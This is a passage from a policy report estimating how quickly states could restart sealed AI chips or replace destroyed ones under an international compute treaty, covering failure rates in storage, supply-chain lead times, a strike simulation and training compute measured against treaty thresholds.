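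Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the newer job, and the most common cause was the stacked memory, at 23%. By contrast, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, but they counted logged errors instead of interrupted jobs, and most of their 1,168 GPUs were older models. A production study cited in *Leto* (2026) found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip on H100s as on the older A100s. The memory stacks are therefore an obvious part to check after long storage.

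An interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip has died. *Leto* also cites data from 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where 22.7% of failures cleared when operators restarted the job on the same hardware. In a study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%.

A few bad servers can cause much of a cluster's trouble. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s that had 17 failures in 55 days. Three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators left a server out of a job. A state restarting old chips could likewise leave its worst servers out of jobs.

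Other operators have reported much higher failure rates. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), 2–5% of the hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed each month, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. The GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019, lasted about 2.8 years on average. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, converts this to a failure rate of about 0.3 a year.

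### How many would fail at restart

RADC's *Impact of Non-Operating Periods on Equipment Reliability* (1985), a US Air Force study, developed models to predict the failure rates of idle equipment for each type of component. A handbook table, *Microelectronics Failure Rates*, puts the failure rate for dormant chips at a tenth of the rate for ordinary equipment on the ground, or a fifth of the rate for equipment in an air-conditioned room. PTC's *Microelectronic Devices Excluding Hybrids* also uses a tenth. These rules of thumb come from much simpler chips, but there is nothing better for accelerators.

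Meta's recent rate is about one interruption a year for every ten chips. The two studies cited in *Leto* suggest that between 27% and 77% of interruptions need more than a restart, which would mean that 3% to 8% of chips have a serious fault in a year of use. This probably overstates permanent failures, since resetting the chip fixes some of these faults.

The table's low estimate is a tenth of 3%, the middle one is a fifth of 8%, and the high one is a fifth of Titan's 30%. The table shows how many of the reference stock's million chips would be dead at restart if they are all H100s and fail independently at a constant rate (own calculation).

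| Estimate | Yearly failure rate in storage | Dead after 2 years | Dead after 5 years | Dead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3% | 6,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Middle | 1.6% | 31,000 | 77,000 | 148,000 |
| High | 6% | 113,000 | 259,000 | 451,000 |

Dead chips are a bigger problem if nobody can replace them, because a state that used only complete servers would lose a whole server when one chip failed. On the middle estimate, 53% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight chips working after five years, and 28% after ten (own calculation).

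But technicians could strip the worst servers to repair the others. After five years this would take at most about 70,000 swaps. If each swap takes an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 technicians working ten-hour days could finish in a week (own calculation). Swapping is easiest with H100s, which come as separate modules. Newer boards may carry several chips, so a state might have to discard good chips along with bad ones.

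The owner could also store spares. Under the middle estimate, it would need to store about 1.17 million chips to have a million working after ten years (own calculation). Operators keep spares even for clusters in constant use. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 used in training, and Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures.

With swaps but no spares, ten years of decay would lengthen a training run of Grok 4's size from 15 days to 17 on the middle estimate and 27 on the high one (own calculation). Bringing the stock back from a warehouse takes at least two months, so the extra computing time makes little difference.

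### Faults that appear after the restart

The state may have more trouble with chips that start normally and then fail under load, because one fault can stop a whole training job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work.

If years in storage doubled the failure rate, such a job would fail every nine minutes, before it had finished recovering from the previous failure, so it would make almost no progress (own calculation).

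Meta's solution divides the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model, as in DiLoCo, so a failed chip stops only its own group. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised useful time to 80%. With twice as many failures, useful time would still be about two-thirds (own calculation). A state with a million chips would probably need similar software even if storage had done no damage.

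Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong answers. In Meta's training job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and their investigations took between several hours and several days. They now look for such servers by running identical training on many servers and comparing the results. A state could test its whole stock this way at once, because each server runs the test on its own.

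### How quickly new chips overtake old ones

A stored chip that still works is as fast as when it was sealed, and it falls behind only if factories make better ones. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It also calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times more cost-effective than the P100 was in 2016, a gain that also averages about 49% a year (own calculation).

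Performance per watt has improved more slowly. The Colossus sites' figures imply that Nvidia's newer chips do about 1.65 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as H100s, a gain of roughly 20% a year (own calculation).

The market value of old chips falls faster than the trend in performance per dollar implies. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an analysis in which the computing a GPU provides loses 70–80% of its value in two years. A 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar would imply a loss of about 55% over the same period (own calculation).

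New chips take time to put to use, though. Lockwood points out that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained even partly on GB200s until December 2025 at the earliest. On Lablup's cluster, existing software didn't fully support the new B200s, and a data-loading fault made the job take more than eight hours to start. A state that had kept the software its old chips ran on would avoid most of these problems.

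If production continues, a million stored chips will soon be a small share of the world's total. According to Epoch AI, shipments of the Google TPUs that Broadcom supplies reached two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, double the previous quarter's figure.

### What better training methods do for old chips

Better methods let the same chips train a more capable model, so the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite could also benefit stored chips.

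The price of running models has also fallen quickly. One study cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Another found yearly factors of 24.5 and 3.23 on two mathematics tests. These prices also reflect cheaper hardware and cover running models rather than training them, so they are only indirect evidence about stored chips.

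Suppose a state seals a million H100s that cost $25 billion and loses 1.6% of them a year. The next table shows what the remaining chips could do over five years. The third column gives the price of new chips with the same total computing power, if factories keep running and performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year. The last three columns show the computing time needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4, depending on how fast training methods improve (own calculation, at 40% utilisation).

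| Years in storage | Working chips | Price of equivalent new chips | No improvement in methods | 1.5 times better each year | 3 times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | $25 billion | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 1 | 984,000 | $17 billion | 15 days | 10 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 953,000 | $7 billion | 15 days | 4.5 days | 14 hours |
| 5 | 923,000 | $3 billion | 16 days | 2 days | 1.6 hours |

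Stored chips lose most of their resale value in five years, but the stockpile becomes more dangerous if AI methods keep improving, because the same chips can then do more. Even if methods become only 1.5 times as efficient each year, a third of the remaining chips would have to fail in storage every year to cancel the gain (own calculation).

The last column probably overstates the danger, since methods would presumably improve more slowly under a treaty. Some new methods might also work poorly on old chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, have hardware for 4-bit arithmetic that H100s lack, and newer accelerators have more memory.

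A treaty that let research continue would therefore have to lower its compute limits over time or shrink the sealed stock. Otherwise, each year in storage would reduce the time the owner needed to train a dangerous model, even though it would have slightly fewer working chips and they would be no faster.

### Storing chips badly on purpose

Negotiators could try to reduce the number of working chips by requiring poor storage. They might ban moisture-proof packing and climate control, or choose a damp warehouse. This would cost almost nothing, and no government would have to accept the shredding of $25 billion of hardware.

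Years in storage would probably do little damage to the chips themselves. The old chips that Casasnovas and White examined had very little corrosion after decades of poor storage. Boards and connectors might deteriorate more, but the owner could repair or replace many of them.

The parties would also have good reasons to object to damp storage. A government that keeps a reserve in case its rival cheats needs to know that the reserve will work, but neither the owner nor the inspectors could tell how many chips had survived unless they switched them on. The damage might also be unequal, since a warehouse in Inner Mongolia is much drier than one in Virginia. Under MIRI's draft, the ruined chips would still count as working ones.

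If the parties want the stock to shrink, they could destroy a tenth of what remains each year instead of relying on decay. That would leave 59% after five years, compared with 74% under the high estimate of decay (own calculation). Inspectors could check every step.

A milder rule would ban maintenance during storage. Owners would then have to deal with flat batteries, old capacitors and dirty cooling loops at once, which might add days or weeks to a restart. Owners would want regular visits to catch leaks and fire hazards, but each visit would also give their technicians some practice. Inspectors could avoid giving them that practice by sending their own maintenance crew.

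## How long it takes to replace destroyed chips

A state that destroyed its chips has to obtain new ones before it can install anything. It could replace the reference stock within months if the factories are still running and it has access to their output, but it might need more than a decade if the factories and the firms that equip them are gone too.

### How an accelerator is made

Production begins with logic wafers, 12-inch discs of silicon on which a factory, or fab, builds the processor's circuits layer by layer. The most advanced chips require ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Wafers spend most of their time in a fab waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website. A government could therefore speed up a batch by moving it to the front of every queue, but this would delay everyone else's wafers.

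Meanwhile, other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. After testing the wafers and cutting them into dies, TSMC mounts the dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

The table's times come mostly from Epoch AI. The exception is the time in the fab, which is a rough assumption.

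| Stage | Typical time | Main firms |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 12 to 16 weeks | TSMC, with ASML's machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | Made in parallel, and needed 8 to 16 weeks before the chip ships | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Wafer testing and cutting | 1 to 4 weeks | TSMC and testing companies |
| Packaging and final testing | About 8 weeks | TSMC |
| Server assembly, delivery and installation | About 3 months | Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta |

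Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. On that assumption, a new accelerator takes five to six months to make from a blank wafer (own calculation). ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says that chips in general take from 12 weeks to more than six months, and that complex chips take the longest.

Factories couldn't easily raise their output in an emergency. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. A government could take wafers from phone makers, but it would soon run out of memory and packaging. All three big memory makers are effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*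 (2026). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that technology companies consistently name chip manufacturing as the main limit on their growth. A state that needed to replace chips quickly would mostly have to take them from other customers.

### One state's stock when the factories keep running

By the end of 2026, chipmakers were probably selling about four million H100-equivalents a month (own calculation, extending 2025 sales at Epoch AI's latest growth rate). The reference stock of one million is about a week's output at that rate. A state that could get a tenth of world output would replace that stock in about ten weeks.

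Replacing the destroyed chips would take few logic wafers relative to TSMC's output. If the reference stock consisted of 400,000 GB300s, with two dies each, it would need about 16,000 wafers at 50 usable dies per wafer. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC's 5-nanometre lines, which include the process used for these chips, finish that many in less than three days (own calculation).

Some replacements may already be in a warehouse. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would replace 70% of the reference stock. In January 2026 Nvidia also held $8.8 billion of unfinished products, valued at cost. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had already entered packaging, so those were at most about two months from completion. A treaty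 that destroyed only installed chips would leave both the finished and the unfinished chips intact.

To replace destroyed chips, the United States would depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the computing power America needs, according to Domino Theory. One TSMC fab in Arizona has been in commercial production since late 2024, and the company has started building a third. But TSMC was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant there when Focus Taiwan reported on the site. If Taiwan refused to help a breakout, the United States could probably still make wafers in Arizona, but it would need another company to package them.

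China has no such supplier. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 45,000 H100-equivalents. At Huawei's 2025 output, replacing the reference stock would take between two and seven years. The Monexus (2026) reports that Huawei planned to double output of its Ascend 910C to about 600,000 a year, though a plan is weak evidence of actual output. Each 910C counts as about 0.77 of an H100, so even at the planned rate, making a million H100-equivalents would take 26 months (own calculation).

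Memory could slow China down further. Samsung shipped about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just as new American export controls ended such sales. At eight stacks per 910C, that is enough for about 875,000 chips (own calculation). Once Huawei used up its stockpile, it would have to rely on smuggling or on Chinese memory makers. If foreign companies sold China finished accelerators, China could avoid these problems and replace its destroyed chips much faster.

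### The whole world's stock when the factories keep running

If every state destroyed its chips, the factories would have far more to replace. We can work out how long this would take from how fast output has been growing.

Suppose output has always grown at a steady rate g and has now reached r chips a month. The doubling time D is ln 2 / g. Adding up all past output gives a stock of

S = r / g

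If output keeps growing at the same rate, the factories will make (r / g)(e^(gT) − 1) chips in the next T months. To replace a share f of the stock, this has to equal f × r / g, which gives

T = D × log₂(1 + f)

For the whole stock, f is 1 and T is exactly one doubling time. This is because the total produced also doubles in each doubling time, so the factories make as many chips in the next one as in all their history. If output stays flat instead, the factories make rT chips, and the answer is

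T = f × D / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × f × D

The table uses the nine-month doubling time that Epoch AI's *AI chips* gave in October 2026, which is growth of about 2.5 times per year (own calculation).

| Share of the world's stock destroyed | Output keeps growing | Output stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 11.7 months |
| 100% | 9 months | 13 months |

Destroying 90% of the stock instead of half therefore adds only three to five months of delay. *Largest AI Data Center* assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, which would add to the delay, but the first chips delivered could be used for training long before the last ones arrived.

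The formula counts every chip ever sold as part of the stock. Many older chips have broken or been retired, so the real stock is smaller and quicker to replace. Growth has also been uneven, and was about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, replacing the whole stock would take about eight months if output kept growing, or 11 months if it stayed flat (own calculation), so the formula's error is small.

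The doubling time matters more. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, based on total capacity since 2022, was seven months, which would give replacement times of seven and ten months. Epoch AI has since seen signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. With a 12-month doubling time, the replacement times would be 12 and 17 months (own calculation).

A treaty would probably push output towards the flat case or below it, because companies would have little reason to build factories for chips that governments planned to destroy. Part of the growth in output comes from better chip designs. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, the total computing power of Google's Broadcom-supplied chip shipments doubled, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. A treaty that froze chip designs would stop that part of the growth. If output had fallen by half before the breakout,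 replacing the whole stock would take 26 months at the reduced rate (own calculation).

### Factories that stand idle

Governments could instead ban the production of AI chips but leave the factories standing. If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, discusses this as a fallback in its notes on a draft treaty. Inspectors would check that factories had closed or were making only non-AI chips.

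The most advanced fabs would probably keep running under a ban on AI chips, because phones, computers and network equipment use most of their wafers. A state breaking out of the ban could start AI wafers in those fabs almost at once. Technicians would have about three months to reopen the packaging and HBM lines while the wafers went through the fab. The first accelerators could be ready in five to six months, the normal production time.

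Reopening a fab that had fully shut down would take longer. When a winter storm cut off power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed about six weeks to return to normal output, even though it still had its staff, supplies and customers. After a shutdown of several years, some chemicals would have expired, the clean rooms would need restoring, and engineers would have to recalibrate hundreds of machines. Many of the people who knew how to run those machines would have found other jobs.

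There seem to be no published figures for how long it takes to reopen an advanced fab after years of disuse, but the time it takes to start up a new one is a reasonable upper limit. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site. An idle fab needs only the ramp-up. It would probably take between six weeks and two years to return to full output, depending on how well its owner had maintained it.

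Reopening the supply chain would require cooperation between several governments. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which is home to two of the three big memory makers, could each delay an American breakout. China has more of its supply chain at home, but its fabs use foreign lithography machines, which may be hard to revive without parts and engineers from their manufacturers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds that China controls raw materials and components that American and allied manufacturers need. Its examples mainly concern robots and vehicles, so they are only indirect evidence that China could delay chipmaking.

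### Factories or lithography machines destroyed

If the fabs are destroyed but their suppliers survive, Wei's figures imply that replacement fabs would take three to five years to reach full output. TSMC's current projects show that even an experienced builder can't do much to shorten this. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC's second Arizona fab should begin volume production in the second half of 2027, and its second Japanese fab in 2028.

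A state wouldn't need full output to replace the reference stock, though. A new fab that finished 5,000 wafers a month would produce the 16,000 needed in a little over three months (own calculation). Packaging lines could probably be ready by then, since TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity nearly fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Memory is more likely to cause a delay, because HBM needs its own fabs.

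The delay would be much longer if the lithography makers were gone too. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) points out that specialists at single sites make some of the machines and optical parts that fabs rely on. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, estimates that replicating the supply chain would probably take over a decade. This is close to Scher and colleagues' figure, and neither estimate comes with a calculation. Engineers who had built EUV machines before might do it faster if they still had their drawings and could work together, which is one reason Krueger wants to break up the teams as well.

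A state could also make chips with older technology. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 on a 7-nanometre process that didn't need EUV machines. Epoch AI counts an A100 as about 0.32 of an H100, so about 3.2 million A100s would match the reference stock (own calculation). Destroying only the EUV machines and the fabs that use them wouldn't stop a state from making these chips.

Losing the EUV supply would change little for China at first because it can't buy EUV machines now. Losing its older foreign lithography machines would be far worse. Chinese toolmakers have not yet produced substitutes that can make advanced chips, so China would have to develop its own or persuade foreign companies to sell it new machines. The United States and its allies would probably recover first because they already have companies that know how to make the tools.

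The notes on If Anyone Builds It recommend stricter controls on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because factories last longer. Otherwise, a country could join a treaty, build up a chip industry with other members' help, and then leave.

### What a simulation of strikes found

A computer model published in July 2026 estimates how much attacks on computing capacity would delay American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It starts from a forecast of each country's computing power and a target for "effective compute", which counts both hardware and improvements in software. It then removes the chips lost in an attack and calculates how much later the country would reach the target.

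Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's existing chips had very little effect on the timeline, because growing production soon replaced them. This fits the replacement times calculated above. Attacking TSMC, SMIC (the Chinese chipmaker) and the packaging plants instead caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, because most of the computing power in the forecast hadn't been built yet. But once a country had installed most of the chips it needed, losing the factories no longer delayed it much.

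Hitting both chips and factories hardly raised the peak delay but kept the attacks effective for longer. The longest delays came from persistent strikes, in which the attacker destroyed 90% of the chips at the start and then 90% of new chips every month.

In the model, a government can nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on chips and factories by giving 90% of the country's surviving chips to its leading AI company for use only in research and development. After an attack on factories alone, this pooling could leave the company with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

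In the model, an attack causes a delay of roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of at most three years. These results depend heavily on the assumption that AI speeds up its own software development, so a country soon needs fewer chips to reach the target. They also depend on the assumption that the country keeps paying for new data centres at the planned rate. Private investors might not want to rebuild a data centre that a missile had just destroyed, though a government could pay for it instead.

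Agreed destruction would probably gain more time than these strikes. States could close factories in many countries without starting a war, and inspectors could keep them closed. If the treaty also restricted research, software would improve more slowly and each lost chip would matter more. But a state that destroyed 90% of its chips could still pool the rest in one project and have as much computing power for research as its leading company had before, if that company had used only a tenth of the national total (own calculation).

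### How much longer rebuilding takes than restarting

The next table gives estimates of the time needed to replace the whole reference stock and get it running (own calculation). Like the restart estimates, they assume that the state still has a powered hall and network equipment. Installing the new chips takes two months with three crews or five months with one, based on xAI's fastest rate. The figures for China assume that it makes its own chips, at a rate between the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output and the output Huawei plans for later years.

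| Condition of the factories | United States and allies | China alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 2 to 8 months | 2 to 7 years |
| Idle but intact | 7 months to 2.6 years | 2.5 to 9 years |
| Destroyed, but toolmakers intact | 2.6 to 5.6 years | 4.5 to 12 years, if toolmakers sell to it |
| Toolmakers destroyed too | Probably over a decade | Probably over a decade |

For the United States and its allies, if factories are running, the low estimate assumes that chips arrive as fast as crews can install them, and the high estimate assumes that the state gets a tenth of world output. If factories are idle, the low estimate assumes that fabs had kept making phone chips, and the high estimate assumes that they needed two years to ramp up. If factories are destroyed, the low estimate assumes that the state uses the first wafers from a fab built in two years, and the high estimate assumes that it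 waits five years for full output. The Chinese figures add similar delays to Huawei's production time. They are rougher because a rebuilt Chinese industry might be much bigger or smaller than today's.

Chips stored as whole racks or servers take 2 to 11 months to restart. With factories running, destroying them would therefore delay the United States and its allies almost no longer than storing them. Replacing the chips could even be faster than restarting them, because old H100s take more than twice as long to install as enough new GB300s to match their computing power. Racks left in place take only three weeks to three months to restart, so destroying those would add more delay.

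If chip factories have sat idle, replacing destroyed chips takes about 5 to 20 months longer than restarting chips stored in a warehouse, comparing low estimates with low and high with high. If the factories have been destroyed too, it takes about two and a half to five years longer. For China, destroying the chips adds roughly two to six years even if every factory keeps running, unless it can buy or smuggle replacements. China could reasonably refuse equal destruction unless the treaty also restricted access to TSMC.

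The gap also shrinks if inspectors have removed the power and cooling equipment. Getting a hall ready for the whole stock would then take 15 months to 3.6 years. A state with access to Taiwan's fabs could make replacement chips in 5 to 26 months, even if it had to reopen idle factories, while builders were still working on the hall. Destroying the chips would add little to that delay unless the factories were gone too.

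## How much training compute each route yields in the first year

A state that restarts in one month may still fall behind one that restarts in three, if it has only a few chips running. Adding up the computing that a state can do over a year is a better comparison than the start date alone. The total is

C(T) = ∫₀ᵀ N(t) × P × u dt

where N(t) is the number of working chips at time t, P is the peak speed of each chip and u is utilisation. If the number of chips stays constant, this is just chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, call this way of measuring a training run the hardware-based approach. The alternative is to work from the size of the model and the amount of training data.

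With an H100's peak rounded to 10^15 FLOP a second, the reference stock at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^20 FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10^25 a day and just over 10^27 a month (own calculation).

Total training compute depends on how many chips are running at each moment, so how quickly a state adds chips matters as well as when it starts. Suppose state A has 100,000 chips training after a week and adds another 900,000 steadily until the end of the year. State B has no chips running for three months, then switches on one million at once. After three months, A has done 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than Grok 4's training run. But B overtakes A within another month, and by the end of the year it has done about 40% more (own calculation).

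### Is 40% utilisation realistic?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, aiming for utilization above 40%. Recent runs have often fallen well short. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of about 21% in the main phase of training and 8% in a later one, on up to 512 GPUs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for two Chinese companies using a version of the H100 with slower connections.

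The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly and averaged 18% overall. The run was interrupted 103 times. It usually resumed within ten minutes, but then took about another half hour to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that counted towards the final model.

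The model's size and data imply that the run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so actual utilisation was about 13% (own calculation). At that rate, the reference stock would take 45 days to match Grok 4 instead of 15.

A restarted cluster might have similar trouble at first and then improve. Near the end of Beam's run, Reflection relaunched the job with a batch of fixes, and the share of productive time rose from 73% to 92%.

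Lower-precision arithmetic can increase the training compute a chip delivers. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that with 4-bit training on newer chips, the useful work can exceed 100% of the 16-bit peak. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would count either the equivalent 16-bit operations or the total operations, whichever is higher, so a state couldn't get under a limit by changing formats.

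The calculations below keep to 40% of the 16-bit peak. That is probably optimistic for a hurried restart, but not impossible.

### The time to cross each limit

The table shows how long different numbers of H100-equivalents would take to exceed each limit in MIRI's draft, the threshold in the EU's AI Act and the compute used to train Grok 4. The times are this report's own calculations and assume 40% utilisation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than its threshold could pose systemic risks.

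| Amount of training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (MIRI: approval needed) | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^23 FLOP (MIRI: ban on further training of older models) | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI: ban on new models) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
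| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 40 years | 4 years | 5 months | 15 days |

The shortest times could not be achieved in practice, because starting a job on a million chips takes longer than 25 seconds. But the middle of the table fits what companies have done. Beam's chips were equivalent to about 15,000 H100s, or 1.5% of the reference stock, and even at their low utilisation they passed 10^24 FLOP in about a week (own calculation).

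MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run at around a million dollars. It acknowledges that such a run on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips.

### Totals for the whole reference stock

The next table gives the total training compute each route yields after 3, 6 and 12 months, in units of 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training run is 5 units. Each cell gives a range from the slow estimate to the fast one (own calculation).

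| Route | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, racks switched off in place | 9 to 27 | 41 to 58 | 104 to 122 |
| Sealed, racks or servers in a warehouse | 0 to 17 | 8 to 48 | 57 to 111 |
| Destroyed, factories running: United States and allies | 0 to 17 | 11 to 48 | 70 to 111 |
| Destroyed, factories running: China alone | 0 | 0.6 to 2 | 5 to 18 |
| Destroyed, factories idle: United States and allies | 0 | 0 | 0 to 58 |
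| Destroyed, factories idle: China alone | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

For sealed chips, the first 100,000 start on the dates estimated earlier, and the rest join at a steady rate until the whole stock is running. If the United States and its allies have kept their factories running, the first 100,000 replacement chips start after four weeks in the best case, the same as chips from a warehouse. In the worst case, they start a week later than warehouse chips do. If the factories have been idle, the first 100,000 start after six months in the best case, and the worst case assumes that no chips arrive within the year. That assumption may be too pessimistic, because a reopened fab could supply 100,000 H100-equivalents long before it reached full output.

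For China, the table assumes that Huawei delivers chips at a steady rate and that each starts work three months after delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of 1.5 to six months for OpenAI's chips, with a middle estimate of about three months.

A state that leaves its racks in place gets by far the most training compute in the first three months. In the slow case, it has done nearly two training runs the size of Grok 4's by then, while a state with its chips in a warehouse is only switching on its first block. By the end of the year the difference is smaller, and in the fast cases it has almost disappeared.

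If the chip factories keep running, the United States gets about as much training compute in the first year from sealed chips as from replacing destroyed ones. In the slow case, replacing destroyed chips yields more, because new chips are quicker to install. China gets at least three times as much in the first year from a sealed stockpile as it would if the chips were destroyed and it had to wait for Huawei to make replacements.

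The table also stops at a million chips, but a state with access to running factories could acquire more. If it took 400,000 H100-equivalents a month, about a tenth of world output in late 2026, it would do roughly 170 × 10^26 FLOP in the year, more than any row in the table, and would need about four gigawatts of power by the end of the year (own calculation, with the same three-month delay). A state with sealed chips could place the same orders, so this doesn't make destruction worse than sealing, but the sealed stock would be a shrinking part of the threat. If installation crews were scarce, the state would do better to have them install new GB300s before old H100s.

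### Totals for a stock of 100,000

A tenth of the chips gives a tenth of the computing rate, but the state doesn't have to wait for the other 900,000 to be ready. This table uses the same units and assumptions (own calculation).

| Route | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, racks switched off in place | 1.7 to 2.9 | 4.9 to 6.1 | 11 to 12 |
| Sealed, racks or servers in a warehouse | 0 to 2.2 | 3.2 to 5.3 | 9.5 to 12 |
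| Destroyed, factories running: United States and allies | 0 to 2.2 | 2.9 to 5.3 | 9.2 to 12 |
| Destroyed, factories running: China alone | 0 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 5.0 to 8.2 |
| Destroyed, factories idle: United States and allies | 0 | 0 | 0 to 6.3 |
| Destroyed, factories idle: China alone | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.9 |

A state with 100,000 chips could complete about two runs of Grok 4's size in a year, compared with 11 to 24 for a state with a million sealed chips. How the chips are stored matters less for the smaller stockpile, because most of the delay in emptying a warehouse comes from the number of machines.

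Destroying a reserve of only 100,000 H100-equivalents would also set China back less than destroying a larger one, because Huawei would take between 2.4 and 8.4 months to make that many, so China could replace them all within the year. Agreeing to store only a small reserve therefore removes much of the difference between sealing the chips and destroying them.

### What the computing buys

A million H100-equivalents is a lot of compute for one project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI needed many of those to serve customers, whereas a state in breakout could use its whole stock for research and training.

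It would probably need much of that for experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on things like testing ideas, generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and expensive run.

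If a state had to spend the same proportion of its chip time on experiments, a run of Grok 4's size, including the experiments, would occupy the whole reference stock for two to five months instead of 15 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take 21 months to four years (own calculation, treating spending as a measure of chip time). A state that had trained frontier models before the treaty would need fewer experiments because it would already know what worked. A state that had followed other developers closely might also need fewer. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

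Researchers can run many experiments at once, each on a small group of chips, while crews install the rest. A state could then start its main training run with a tested method as soon as the large cluster is ready. Compute in the first few weeks may therefore be more useful than the same amount later.

A state that had kept its model weights (the trained parameters) could also build on them instead of starting again. This matters more than it used to because developers now get much of their improvement from later stages of training. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute for GPT-5 overall once experiments are included.

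After Beam's main training run, Reflection spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with roughly 10,500 GB300s, using about twice as much chip time as the main run. A state that already had a similar base model could do the same work in about a week with 100,000 H100-equivalents (own calculation, if the work can be spread over that many chips). It might not need to train its own base model. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download.

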